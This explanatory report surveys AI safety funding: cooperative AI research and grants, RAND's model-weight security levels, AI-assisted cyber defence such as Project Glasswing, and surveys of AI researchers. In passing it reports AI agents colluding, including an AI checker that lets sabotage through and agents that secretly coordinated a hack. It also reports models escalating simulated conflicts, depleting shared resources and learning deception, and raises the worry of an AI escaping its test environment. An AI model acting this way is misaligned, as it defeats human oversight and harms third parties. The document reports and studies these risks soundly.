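Repeated dealing can also make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose each agent refuses to trade again with a partner that has cheated it, and each deal leads to another with probability p. Honest trading is then worth an average of 40/(1 − p) dollars to the buyer, while cheating is worth $100 once. The buyer does at least as well by being honest when p is 60% or more. The seller has less to gain from cheating, so a probability of one third is enough.

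People already use contracts, deposits and reputations for this purpose. AI agents might be able to go further, for example by letting a trading partner inspect their code before a deal. Hammond and colleagues caution that many results on such methods are still theoretical.

### The 2020 research programme

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* named the field and set out a research programme for it. Most of its authors worked at DeepMind, and its lead author, Allan Dafoe, was then at Oxford. They organised the research around four things cooperation needs (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) and used self-driving cars to explain them.

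A car needs to understand other road users, for example to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it. It also needs to communicate, perhaps to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road. Commitment matters when a driver waiting for a parking space is blocking traffic, because the driver would let the other cars past if they could credibly promise not to take the space. Institutions are the rules and norms that shape everyone's choices, such as a congestion charge that leaves drivers as a whole better off.

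Different failures need different remedies. In the data sale, both agents already know all the payoffs, so better understanding or communication would not change the outcome. But if the buyer's agent did not know that the data cost only $20 to prepare, it might offer too little or give up on a deal that would have suited both owners.

Dafoe and colleagues also described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that should obey them, and cooperation as mainly a "horizontal" one, between parties whose wishes all count. The programme also covers tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software or systems that help a group reach a decision. They suggested that such tools might eventually help countries prepare for pandemics, where countries would gain from sharing data and supplies but fear that others will break an agreement to share in a crisis.

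### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Five years later, Hammond and colleagues focused on what could go wrong. They say agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to reach it together. Agents are in conflict when their goals differ and the outcome could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others, as in the failed data sale. Agents collude when they cooperate where they ought to compete.

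Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can also pursue selfish aims more effectively.

To demonstrate miscoordination, the researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on different rules of the road. One learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. A pair of models without this training failed to clear the road in 2 of 40 simulations, while the pair trained on conflicting rules failed in 31. The researchers chose the conflicting rules themselves, so the experiment shows how much harm incompatible conventions can do, but not how often real agents will have them.

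Funders' evidence on conflict comes from other groups. Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested 15 language models in GovSim, a set of simulations in which agents share a lake full of fish, a common pasture or a limit on pollution. An agent gains by taking more than its share, but if all the agents do so, the resource collapses. Even with the best models, the resource survived in only 54% of runs. Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested showed some escalation, even when the simulation began without a dispute and peaceful options were available.

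The GovSim result is the more useful of the two for judging everyday agents, because shared resources are much more common than wars. But both experiments used models that are now several generations old. A stronger model might foresee the collapse of the fish stock, or it might deplete the stock faster.

The best evidence of collusion comes from German petrol stations, which in 2017 began to adopt software that sets prices automatically, partly in response to competitors' prices. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28%, for example from 10 cents a litre to 12.8 cents. Pricing software can learn to set high prices because they are more profitable, without anyone telling it to collude, and these programs were much simpler than today's AI agents.

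Collusion also threatens some methods of making AI safe. A developer may use one AI system to check another's work, but the check is useless if the checker quietly lets sabotage through. Research on cooperation therefore also has to cover how to prevent cooperation.

### Macroscopic and the Cooperative AI Foundation

Most of the field's early philanthropic money came from a Swiss non-profit that began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and is now called Macroscopic. According to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* (2023), a wiki entry on an effective altruism site, the non-profit committed $15 million to the new Cooperative AI Foundation in May 2021 and another $3 million that September to Carnegie Mellon University, for a laboratory led by Vincent Conitzer, who works on game theory for AI.

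Macroscopic is mainly concerned with conflicts much larger than a failed sale. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* (2026) lists reducing existential risks from conflict among the organisation's aims, with cooperative AI as one means. The fear is that powerful AI systems acting for rival states or companies might threaten one another and then carry out the threats. The ability to make commitments could be dangerous here. A weapon that retaliates automatically deters more convincingly if nobody can switch it off, but then nobody can stop it after a false alarm.

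AI systems might also help prevent such conflicts by monitoring agreements or finding compromises that people missed. Hammond and colleagues doubt that greater intelligence will be enough. They compare AI systems to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still fight among themselves.

Macroscopic Ventures' limit of $100 million a year covers investments as well as grants, according to *Macroscopic Ventures*, its profile on the jobs site Idealist. The figure that Manifund lists for Macroscopic's 2026 donations is therefore probably too high. Cooperative AI also shares the money with causes such as animal welfare and the welfare of AI systems.

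The Cooperative AI Foundation chooses projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the same criteria that Open Philanthropy used. Its first twelve grants, listed in Cooperative AI Foundation (2024), came to roughly $3.1 million, about a fiftieth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution. The two largest, at $500,000 each, went to Conitzer's laboratory and a Stanford project on how people judge whether one agent is helping or hindering another. A Harvard team received $233,264 to study how an AI system could serve a group whose members want different things. Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) lists later grants, including $150,974 for research on agents that can adapt quickly and safely to new teams.

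The foundation also tries to bring people into the field. It offers fellowships to doctoral students, runs a summer school, and in June 2026 completed what it called Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship. It also supports early-career researchers through other organisations. *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* (Tilli and Eddington, 2025) describes one who developed a way to measure how much power a language-model agent has over its surroundings.

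In 2023 the foundation paid $134,175 for a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The contestants' agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot, a collection of simulated games in which the players' interests partly conflict. The contest attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams competing for $10,000 in prizes, so a small prize fund was evidently enough to attract interest in the subject.

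The same people have shaped both the field's ideas and its funding. Dafoe is a trustee of the foundation, and its research director, Lewis Hammond, was the 2025 report's lead author. Another trustee, Jesse Clifton, makes grants for Macroscopic and worked on the report. The foundation funds further work on GovSim, which the report uses as evidence. Much of the case for cooperative AI comes from people whose work depends on it, though this doesn't make the experiments wrong.

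### The 2026 call for proposals

A broader group of funders entered the field in June 2026, when the foundation, Google DeepMind and three others opened their joint funding call on the safety of many interacting agents. The call has a budget of up to $10 million, two-thirds of Macroscopic's original commitment to the foundation.

Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that millions of agents from different organisations will soon negotiate and trade with each other. Applicants could propose realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces, or study how abilities and failures emerge in networks of agents. They could also test the systems that agents will use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments, or develop ways to monitor large groups of agents and limit the harm they do.

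The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out the terms of a funding call run by Schmidt Sciences. Researchers could ask for up to $300,000 for an exploratory project, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious one, with projects lasting one or two years. The full budget would pay for ten projects at $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000. Companies can take part, but a university or non-profit has to lead. Schmidt Sciences normally pays one year at a time and may stop if a project makes too little progress.

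Applicants also had to explain why commercial interests were unlikely to solve their problem. A payment company, for example, would profit from a secure deposit system for agents, but would have much less reason to study how agents on rival platforms might together cause a market crash, since no single platform would be responsible.

Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to announce their decisions in the autumn. By late October the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog.

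### Skills that also help agents cheat

Dafoe and colleagues raised the most serious objection to their own programme: many of the skills useful for cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent that understands what its partner wants can use that knowledge to find a fair deal or to find the partner's weaknesses. To gain trust, an agent has to learn which messages others will believe, which also helps it lie to them.

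Commitments have this problem even in the data sale. A seller's agent that can commit to deliver only if the buyer pays $60 can also commit to deliver only for $99. The buyer would still be $1 better off accepting, while the seller would gain $79. If the buyer's agent has also committed to pay no more than $21, the sale falls through and the ability to commit has made things worse. A criminal's agent could use the same ability to threaten to destroy the buyer's records unless it receives a ransom.

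Better cooperation can also harm outsiders, as when sellers agree to raise prices. Anderson notes that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had secretly coordinated with one another. Better cooperative skills would have made that attack more effective.

Dafoe and colleagues replied that widespread improvements in cooperation probably do more good than harm. Cooperation directly benefits those who take part, while improvements in coercion tend to cancel out, just as two chess players who both train hard stay evenly matched. They also argued that larger and more inclusive forms of cooperation have tended to prevail in biological evolution and human history.

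The chess comparison holds only if both sides improve by about the same amount. A company with a much better negotiating agent than its customers would gain at their expense. Threats can also lead to destruction, not just a transfer of wealth. Dafoe and colleagues answered that deterrence often prevents this, citing the restraint of nuclear powers, but one avoided nuclear war is weak evidence for a general rule.

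A better answer is to choose research that helps cooperation more than coercion, which the foundation calls "differential progress". Dafoe and colleagues suggested, for example, that commitments requiring everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than those an agent can make alone. A victim would not sign a contract that allowed someone to blackmail it.

The principle is harder to apply to other grants. The foundation gave £10,000 for research on opponent shaping, in which an agent influences how another agent learns. The aim was to steer both agents towards a better outcome, but an agent could use the same method to teach its opponent to give in. Another grant paid $450,000 for tests of how well language models negotiate and deceive. Developers need such tests to detect deceptive models, but could also use them to train models to deceive better.

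### From toy games to working agents

Much of this research has used small simulated worlds, where each agent has a few possible moves and the researcher sets the payoffs. Real agents can send any message, misunderstand their instructions or stop taking part. A method that produces cooperation in a simulation may depend on conditions that don't hold elsewhere, such as every agent learning in the same way.

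Hammond and colleagues conceded much of this point in 2025. Methods that teach agents to reward one another for cooperating had worked with relatively simple agents, and researchers had made some progress with harder games. But the methods had not really transferred to language-model agents or to real settings. That is disappointing after several years of work, although suitable agents had only recently appeared.

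The foundation's later grants moved closer to practice. At least three of the first twelve involved language models, and the 2026 call made realistic test environments a priority. Even a realistic marketplace is still a simulation, and Hammond and colleagues want researchers to check how well such tests predict what happens in actual use. The evidence from German petrol prices is valuable because economists could measure the effect on real customers.

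### An old subject under a new name?

Researchers have simulated interacting agents since the 1970s, and economists have studied bargaining for even longer. A sceptical donor might suspect that "cooperative AI" is a label for work that universities would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy had a similar worry about some of the first safety grants.

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged the long history and defended the new field as a bet that people who rarely talk to each other would make progress if they did. They also argued that machine learning had concentrated too much on games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. About 10–15% of machine-learning papers' citations to research on interacting agents were to work on such games, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other research on interacting agents.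 They sorted the papers by keywords such as "chess", so the figures are rough, but the difference is large.

The imbalance is a reason to fund neglected kinds of game, though donors could have done that without naming a field. The more important question is whether the grants led to research that would not otherwise have happened, and some probably did. A grant of £166,370 to Oxford, for instance, paid for the first postdoctoral researcher in a new laboratory. Grants to established professors are harder to judge, because the professors might have found the money elsewhere.

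AI agents may also routinely bargain with near-copies of themselves, which raises questions that seldom come up between human traders. Suppose both agents in the data sale run on the same model and have similar instructions. They will probably make the same choice, so an agent might reason that honesty will bring its owner $40 and cheating will bring nothing. Some decision theorists consider this a good reason to be honest, while others object that one agent's choice does not cause the other's. The agents' similarity could also make it easier for them to collude.

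## What security research do they fund, and why?

Research on alignment or cooperation does little good if somebody steals the model. A developer may spend months training a system to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief who copies the weights can train those refusals away. Some funders therefore pay for AI security research. They and the AI companies also fund work on using AI for cyber defence, which protects other people's software rather than the models.

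The two aims need different kinds of help. Each frontier developer has to protect its own models, with guards, locked-down computers and fewer staff with access to the weights. Thousands of companies and volunteers, most of whom have never trained a model, have to repair the world's software.

### Why funders count theft as a safety problem

RAND, an American non-profit that researches public policy, explains in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights are a valuable target because a thief who has them can skip the expense of training. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and expertise, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which is easier to steal, and computers to run it on. RAND put the running cost at less than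 half a cent for 750 words.

Most of a developer's safeguards work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls. There, the developer can filter requests, close the accounts of customers who seem to be planning an attack, or withdraw a model that proves dangerous. It can do none of this with a stolen copy, and it can't get the copy back.

Theft could also leave less time for safety work. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its nearest rival and plans to spend six months of that lead testing a model. If the rival steals the weights, the lead disappears and the developer will be tempted to skip the tests. This argument applies only to developers that would spend the time on safety.

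Companies have a commercial motive to guard their model weights, but it gives them little reason to consider the harm a terrorist group could do to everyone else with a stolen model. RAND therefore treats the weights of the most capable models as a possible matter of national security.

RAND leaves out models whose developers publish the weights, since there is no point in guarding one copy of something anyone can download. The benefit of preventing the theft of a guarded model depends on how far it is ahead of the best open model.

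### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including password theft, bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could carry out each. They then sorted attackers into five categories and described the security that a developer would need against each.

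| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
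| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation of weights not in production use, and eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Strength in one place can't make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one way in. For example, strong encryption of the main copy of the weights doesn't help if a researcher keeps another copy on a laptop. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research group FAR AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, which wouldn't meet even SL2.

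One of the SL4 measures limits how fast data can leave the hardware that holds the weights. A large model's weights can fill terabytes, while its answers are short pieces of text. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, the hardware could still send out about 17,000 words of English a second, but copying one terabyte of weights would take 116 days, so the security team would have a good chance of noticing. A popular chatbot has to send out far more text, and raising the limit to allow this would also let a thief copy the weights faster. RAND's experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and badly hamper legitimate users.

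In 2024, RAND judged that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. Developers would need equipment that nobody had built, and probably help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would keep everyone out, and others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. The lower levels are therefore a fairly reliable checklist, but a company that claims to have reached SL4 is relying on a contested judgement about what it requires.

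Dan Lahav, a co-author of the report, also runs an AI security company, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Such a company gains when developers aim for higher security levels. But the point that a stolen model escapes its developer's controls doesn't depend on his judgement.

Researchers have since used RAND's levels as a common vocabulary. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for AI data centres while keeping researchers productive. RAND has also studied how the nuclear, chemical and healthcare industries enforce security rules. Its researchers concluded that an effective system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance and penalties. The 2024 levels cover only the requirements of these, and RAND did not intend them as a complete standard.

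### What donors can pay for

A foundation can pay for security research that every developer could use. For example, RAND recommended developing hardware that would let a model answer questions without letting anyone copy its weights. A company might hesitate to pay for such a device if rivals could copy the design, which is the usual argument for outside funding.

Coefficient Giving is the largest outside funder of AI security, but its published total for 2025 doesn't separate security from its other AI safety work. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND says that supporters' gifts paid for its report on model weights but doesn't name the donors. The same few people advise on alignment and on security. In the report, RAND thanks Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, for help with editing and review,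 and lists Geoffrey Irving, who now runs Resolution, among the experts it consulted.

The Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit that supports emerging technologies, makes much smaller grants. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000, along with computing power and desks in San Francisco or Berlin. "Secure AI" is one of the institute's focus areas, but its 2026 request for proposals has no separate strand for protecting model weights. The closest topic is local computing, meaning machines that individuals or communities own and control. This would make users less dependent on a few large companies, but it wouldn't make those companies' weights harder to steal. The institute also invites work on insurance against AI risks, which could eventually reward developers for better security, because insurers can charge a careless company more if they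 have a way to judge its defences.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is trying to get frontier developers to inspect one another. According to Manifund, it has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting "Independently Supervised and Peer-Assisted" inspections. As the name suggests, staff from one developer would help examine another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for dangers that exist before a model goes on sale, such as a leak from the laboratory or an AI system escaping its test environment.

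Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5 million of the prize. He will add $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to another $5 million, so $10 million from them would bring the total to $20 million. The prize has no deadline and no formal application, but prospective inspectors can ask in advance whether a plan is eligible. The fund will also consider grants to help prepare inspections.

Engineers at a rival company may be the best people to spot a developer's security weaknesses, because they run similar systems, but the developer would be especially reluctant to let them in. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the 2024 report, warns that some of a developer's valuable ideas could leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Whoever supervises the visit would have to let the engineers see enough to find security flaws without letting them learn how their rival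 trains its models.

Even $20 million is only about a tenth of what Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, so the money alone is unlikely to persuade a frontier developer. But it might help employees who already want inspections convince their managers. A prize also has an advantage over an ordinary grant, because the fund keeps most of its money if no company agrees.

### Why use AI to defend other software?

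Almost all software contains flaws, and some of them let an intruder steal data or shut down a hospital's computers. Finding these flaws used to take rare skill. Anthropic argues in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models have made it much cheaper and easier to find flaws and work out how to exploit them. The same models can help the software's owners find and fix the flaws before intruders exploit them.

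Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and one repair can protect every user. But an attacker can act alone and needs only one flaw, while defenders have to write an update and get people to install it. Giving defenders the best models first is useful only if they can finish the repairs before attackers get comparable models.

Suppose defenders get a new model nine months before attackers have anything as good, and find a software flaw in the first month. The people who maintain the software need three months to fix it, and users take another three to install the update. The flaw is then gone two months before attackers catch up. If the fix takes six months instead of three, attackers have a month to exploit the flaw.

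Zaremba gives a similar reason for the OpenAI Foundation to help defenders with few resources, who he expects will struggle to adopt AI defences quickly enough. For example, a small water company with one computer technician may take months to install an update that a big bank could install overnight. The foundation also wants to prepare for new security problems that artificial general intelligence will bring. That part of its programme is closer to the long-term safety research that other donors fund.

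More secure software can help protect AI systems too, since developers store model weights on computers that run the same operating systems as everyone else's. But developers would still have to deal with bribery, careless employees and extra copies of the weights.

### Grants and the AI Cyber Challenge

OpenAI opened its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023 with a budget of $1 million. It offered money or API credits in steps of $10,000 and refused to consider offensive security projects. In February 2026 it added $10 million in API credits, with priority for open-source software and critical infrastructure. In September it offered $1 billion in subsidised tools and training. The later sums are mostly for use of OpenAI's own products, so the programmes are partly a way of finding customers.

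The joint AI Safety Fund has paid for research that measures security risks. Its last round included a University of Illinois project to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can use a computer, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Developers can use such tests to judge when a model needs tighter controls, but the tests don't repair any software.

The American defence research agency DARPA tested whether AI systems could do the repairs as well. In its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems that had to find flaws in open-source software and write patches (small changes to the code that remove a flaw) without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs so they could score the results. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the competition, partly with credits for their models.

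Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted and wrote patches for 11 of them. The three leading teams shared $8.5 million, including $4 million for the winner, Team Atlanta.

The challenge rewarded teams for patching flaws as well as finding them, which gave them a reason to work on patching, the slower half of the job. The final was still easier than real maintenance in one respect, because the organisers could test patches automatically. A maintainer also has to decide whether a change will cause trouble for other users and be willing to look after it for years.

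### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic claimed that such models could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

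The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits to use the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, $2.5 million of it through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. (A token is about three-quarters of a word.)

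Mythos Preview had already found some very old flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers had fixed both flaws before Anthropic described them.

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic said several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

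The Mozilla result is more useful evidence than the partners' total because Mozilla also fixed the bugs. The total counts bugs found, and finding a bug can make people safer only once someone fixes it. The total also comes from Anthropic and its partners, who could not yet publish most of the details without exposing users to attack.

### Who gets access first

All the launch partners were American. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including many more providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also gained access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more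 organizations* (2026).

Starting with the most widely used software makes sense because one fix can protect millions of people. But it also means that large organisations, which can usually afford good security already, get help first. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools, but there are only about 200 members so far.

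The programme gave AI companies a good deal of power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Willison, an independent software developer, thought the danger might justify a huge investment in defence, but also saw bad news for developers who, like him, were not trusted partners.

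OpenAI has a two-tier trusted-access scheme. It checks the identity and purpose of security researchers and organisations before giving them models that could speed up their defensive work, while other users get more restricted versions. Anthropic has taken a similar approach. When it launched Fable 5, a more restricted model, in June, it admitted to Axios that its controls might also turn away some legitimate security work. In October it expanded its own scheme to three tiers, and Glasswing members moved into the Specialized Access tier.

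These schemes have to tell defenders from attackers, although both may ask a model the same question. A company testing its own website and a criminal trying to break into it both need to know where the site is weak. Checking who is asking is therefore more promising than judging the question alone, but it favours people with a known employer. A volunteer who maintains an important program may find it harder to prove that she qualifies.

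Access schemes also depend on AI security, since vetting customers achieves little if someone can steal the model's weights. Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos leaked because of human error and a badly configured website system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The leak shows that a frontier developer can make an ordinary mistake, although a blog post is much less sensitive than a model's weights and Anthropic presumably guards the two very differently.

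### Reports arrive faster than repairs

Anthropic has also used Claude models to scan open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. The results show how far repairs have fallen behind. The May numbers of reports and patches below come from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard for tracking its reports (Anthropic, 2026).

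| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled in just over five months, but the number still unpatched tripled. Anthropic sent maintainers an average of 21 reports a day over that period, and they patched about three a day. Some of the outstanding reports may be mistaken, and others were too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers don't announce.

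Users remain vulnerable until they install a published patch, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to find the flaw in the old version.

Anthropic says that finding flaws is no longer the hard part. People have to check each report, and Anthropic hired six security firms to help. By November, Anthropic and the firms had reviewed 6,376 possible flaws and judged 94% of them to be real. This figure overstates how useful the reports are, because it includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because no attacker can reach the faulty code.

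Nearly two-thirds of the reports went to maintainers without this independent check, some at the maintainers' request. If each of those 3,225 reports took two hours to investigate, that would take about three years of full-time work, not including time to write patches. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says its teams consider a maintainer's existing workload when deciding whom to contact.

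The reports may also make bugs look more urgent than they are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Anthropic's reviewers had found a similar problem in May, when they confirmed 62% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. A maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings could fix a minor bug before a serious one.

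Garrity also found gaps in the records. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws at the time, but its detailed list marked only 202 as fixed. Maintainers had fixed at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but his comparisons used Anthropic's published data. He still thought tools like Claude were very useful for finding bugs.

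The results were less encouraging for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos reported five flaws to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real security flaw. Five reports are too few to estimate an error rate, and curl's code may have been unusually clean. But Stenberg had to investigate all five to find the security flaw.

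Companies fixing their own code have done much better. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with the help of a publicly available Claude model. Anthropic attributes this to customers not having to wait for volunteers. But CyberScoop reports that three security organisations concluded in a joint report that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers can use AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

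So far, Glasswing has most clearly helped organisations with paid engineers. The case that it favours defenders in general is weaker, since many companies use open-source software whose maintainers can't keep up. Anthropic's later spending is partly a response to this. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* introduces a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, including by writing patches. Credits will be useful where a model can do the work, but they won't pay volunteers for their time, and the $4 million in direct donations at the launch was small compared with the credits.

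### Do the companies sell protection from their own products?

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He rejected the widespread belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so few of them. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust its claims without seeing the details.

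The best evidence against Schneier's view of the model's abilities comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. However, those tests measure skill at attacking, and Schneier was writing about finding flaws. The model also did best on two new academic benchmarks, but Anthropic had supported their development.

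Anthropic responds to the complaint about secrecy by saying that publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The industry usually waits 90 days before revealing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. For each unpublished finding, Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash, which is a string of characters calculated from the text. Anyone can recalculate the hash when the details come out, and even a small change to the text would give a different result. This makes it hard for Anthropic to rewrite a finding later, but it doesn't show outsiders whether the finding is important.

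A broader charge is that AI companies are selling protection from a danger they helped create. Anthropic built a model it thought would make attacks easier, gave defenders a temporary supply of credits, and set a price for continued use. It also sells Claude Security. A company that builds its defences around Claude will find it hard to stop paying, especially if Anthropic's next model makes attackers more capable.

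Anthropic says the model's cyber skills came from its general ability to write and reason about code. This is plausible, because a programmer who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. In June, Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. If so, holding back its own model would only have delayed the danger, and defenders needed to start work.

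The prediction had some outside support. Willison noted in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws. Schneier's claim that other models were just as good would also help Anthropic, since it would mean the company had not created a new danger on its own. But every developer can use the same argument to justify building the next model, and together they bring the danger closer. Anthropic's reply justifies giving defenders access first better than it justifies building such capable models so quickly.

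The conflict of interest would be smaller if someone else decided who got access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best place for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Anthropic was still running its access scheme itself when it expanded the scheme in October.

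## Have AI researchers accepted the case?

Most people who make the case for safety funding also give the money, receive it or advise on it. To learn what other AI researchers think, a small research project called AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Just over 70% of respondents now say society should give safety research a higher priority, up from about half in the first survey.

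In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now, offering five answers from "much less" to "much more". They defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving what they can do. Their examples include making models easier to interpret, formal verification, research on long-term existential risks, and policy research on AI's public benefits.

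| Survey taken in | Whom it invited | Respondents | Response rate | Want safety research prioritised more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 47% or 49% |
| 2022 | Authors at two conferences | 738 | About 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | Authors at six venues | 1,580 | 10% | 72% |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives the 2016 result as 49%, but *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports a separate survey, gives it as 47%. In 2023 the organisers put the question to 1,329 randomly chosen respondents. The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on a survey that AI Impacts published in September 2026. Researchers answered it in December 2024, so it can't show how they reacted to the events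 of 2026.

### Who answers the survey

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the survey results are not much skewed, even though people who already worry about AI might be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents $50 each. 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them wanted more safety research, excluding them would lower the share of 2023 respondents who wanted it only from 70% to about 67%.

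The people who never replied are a bigger problem. In 2024 the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. If fewer than about 48% of the people who didn't reply want more safety research, there is no majority for it among everyone invited. Their views would have to differ greatly from those of the people who replied. The published checks don't suggest so large a difference, but with a 10% response rate they can't rule it out.

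Women responded to the 2023 survey at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of the risk. The 2024 sample probably has too few people from frontier developers, because those companies now publish less at the conferences used to compile the invitation list.

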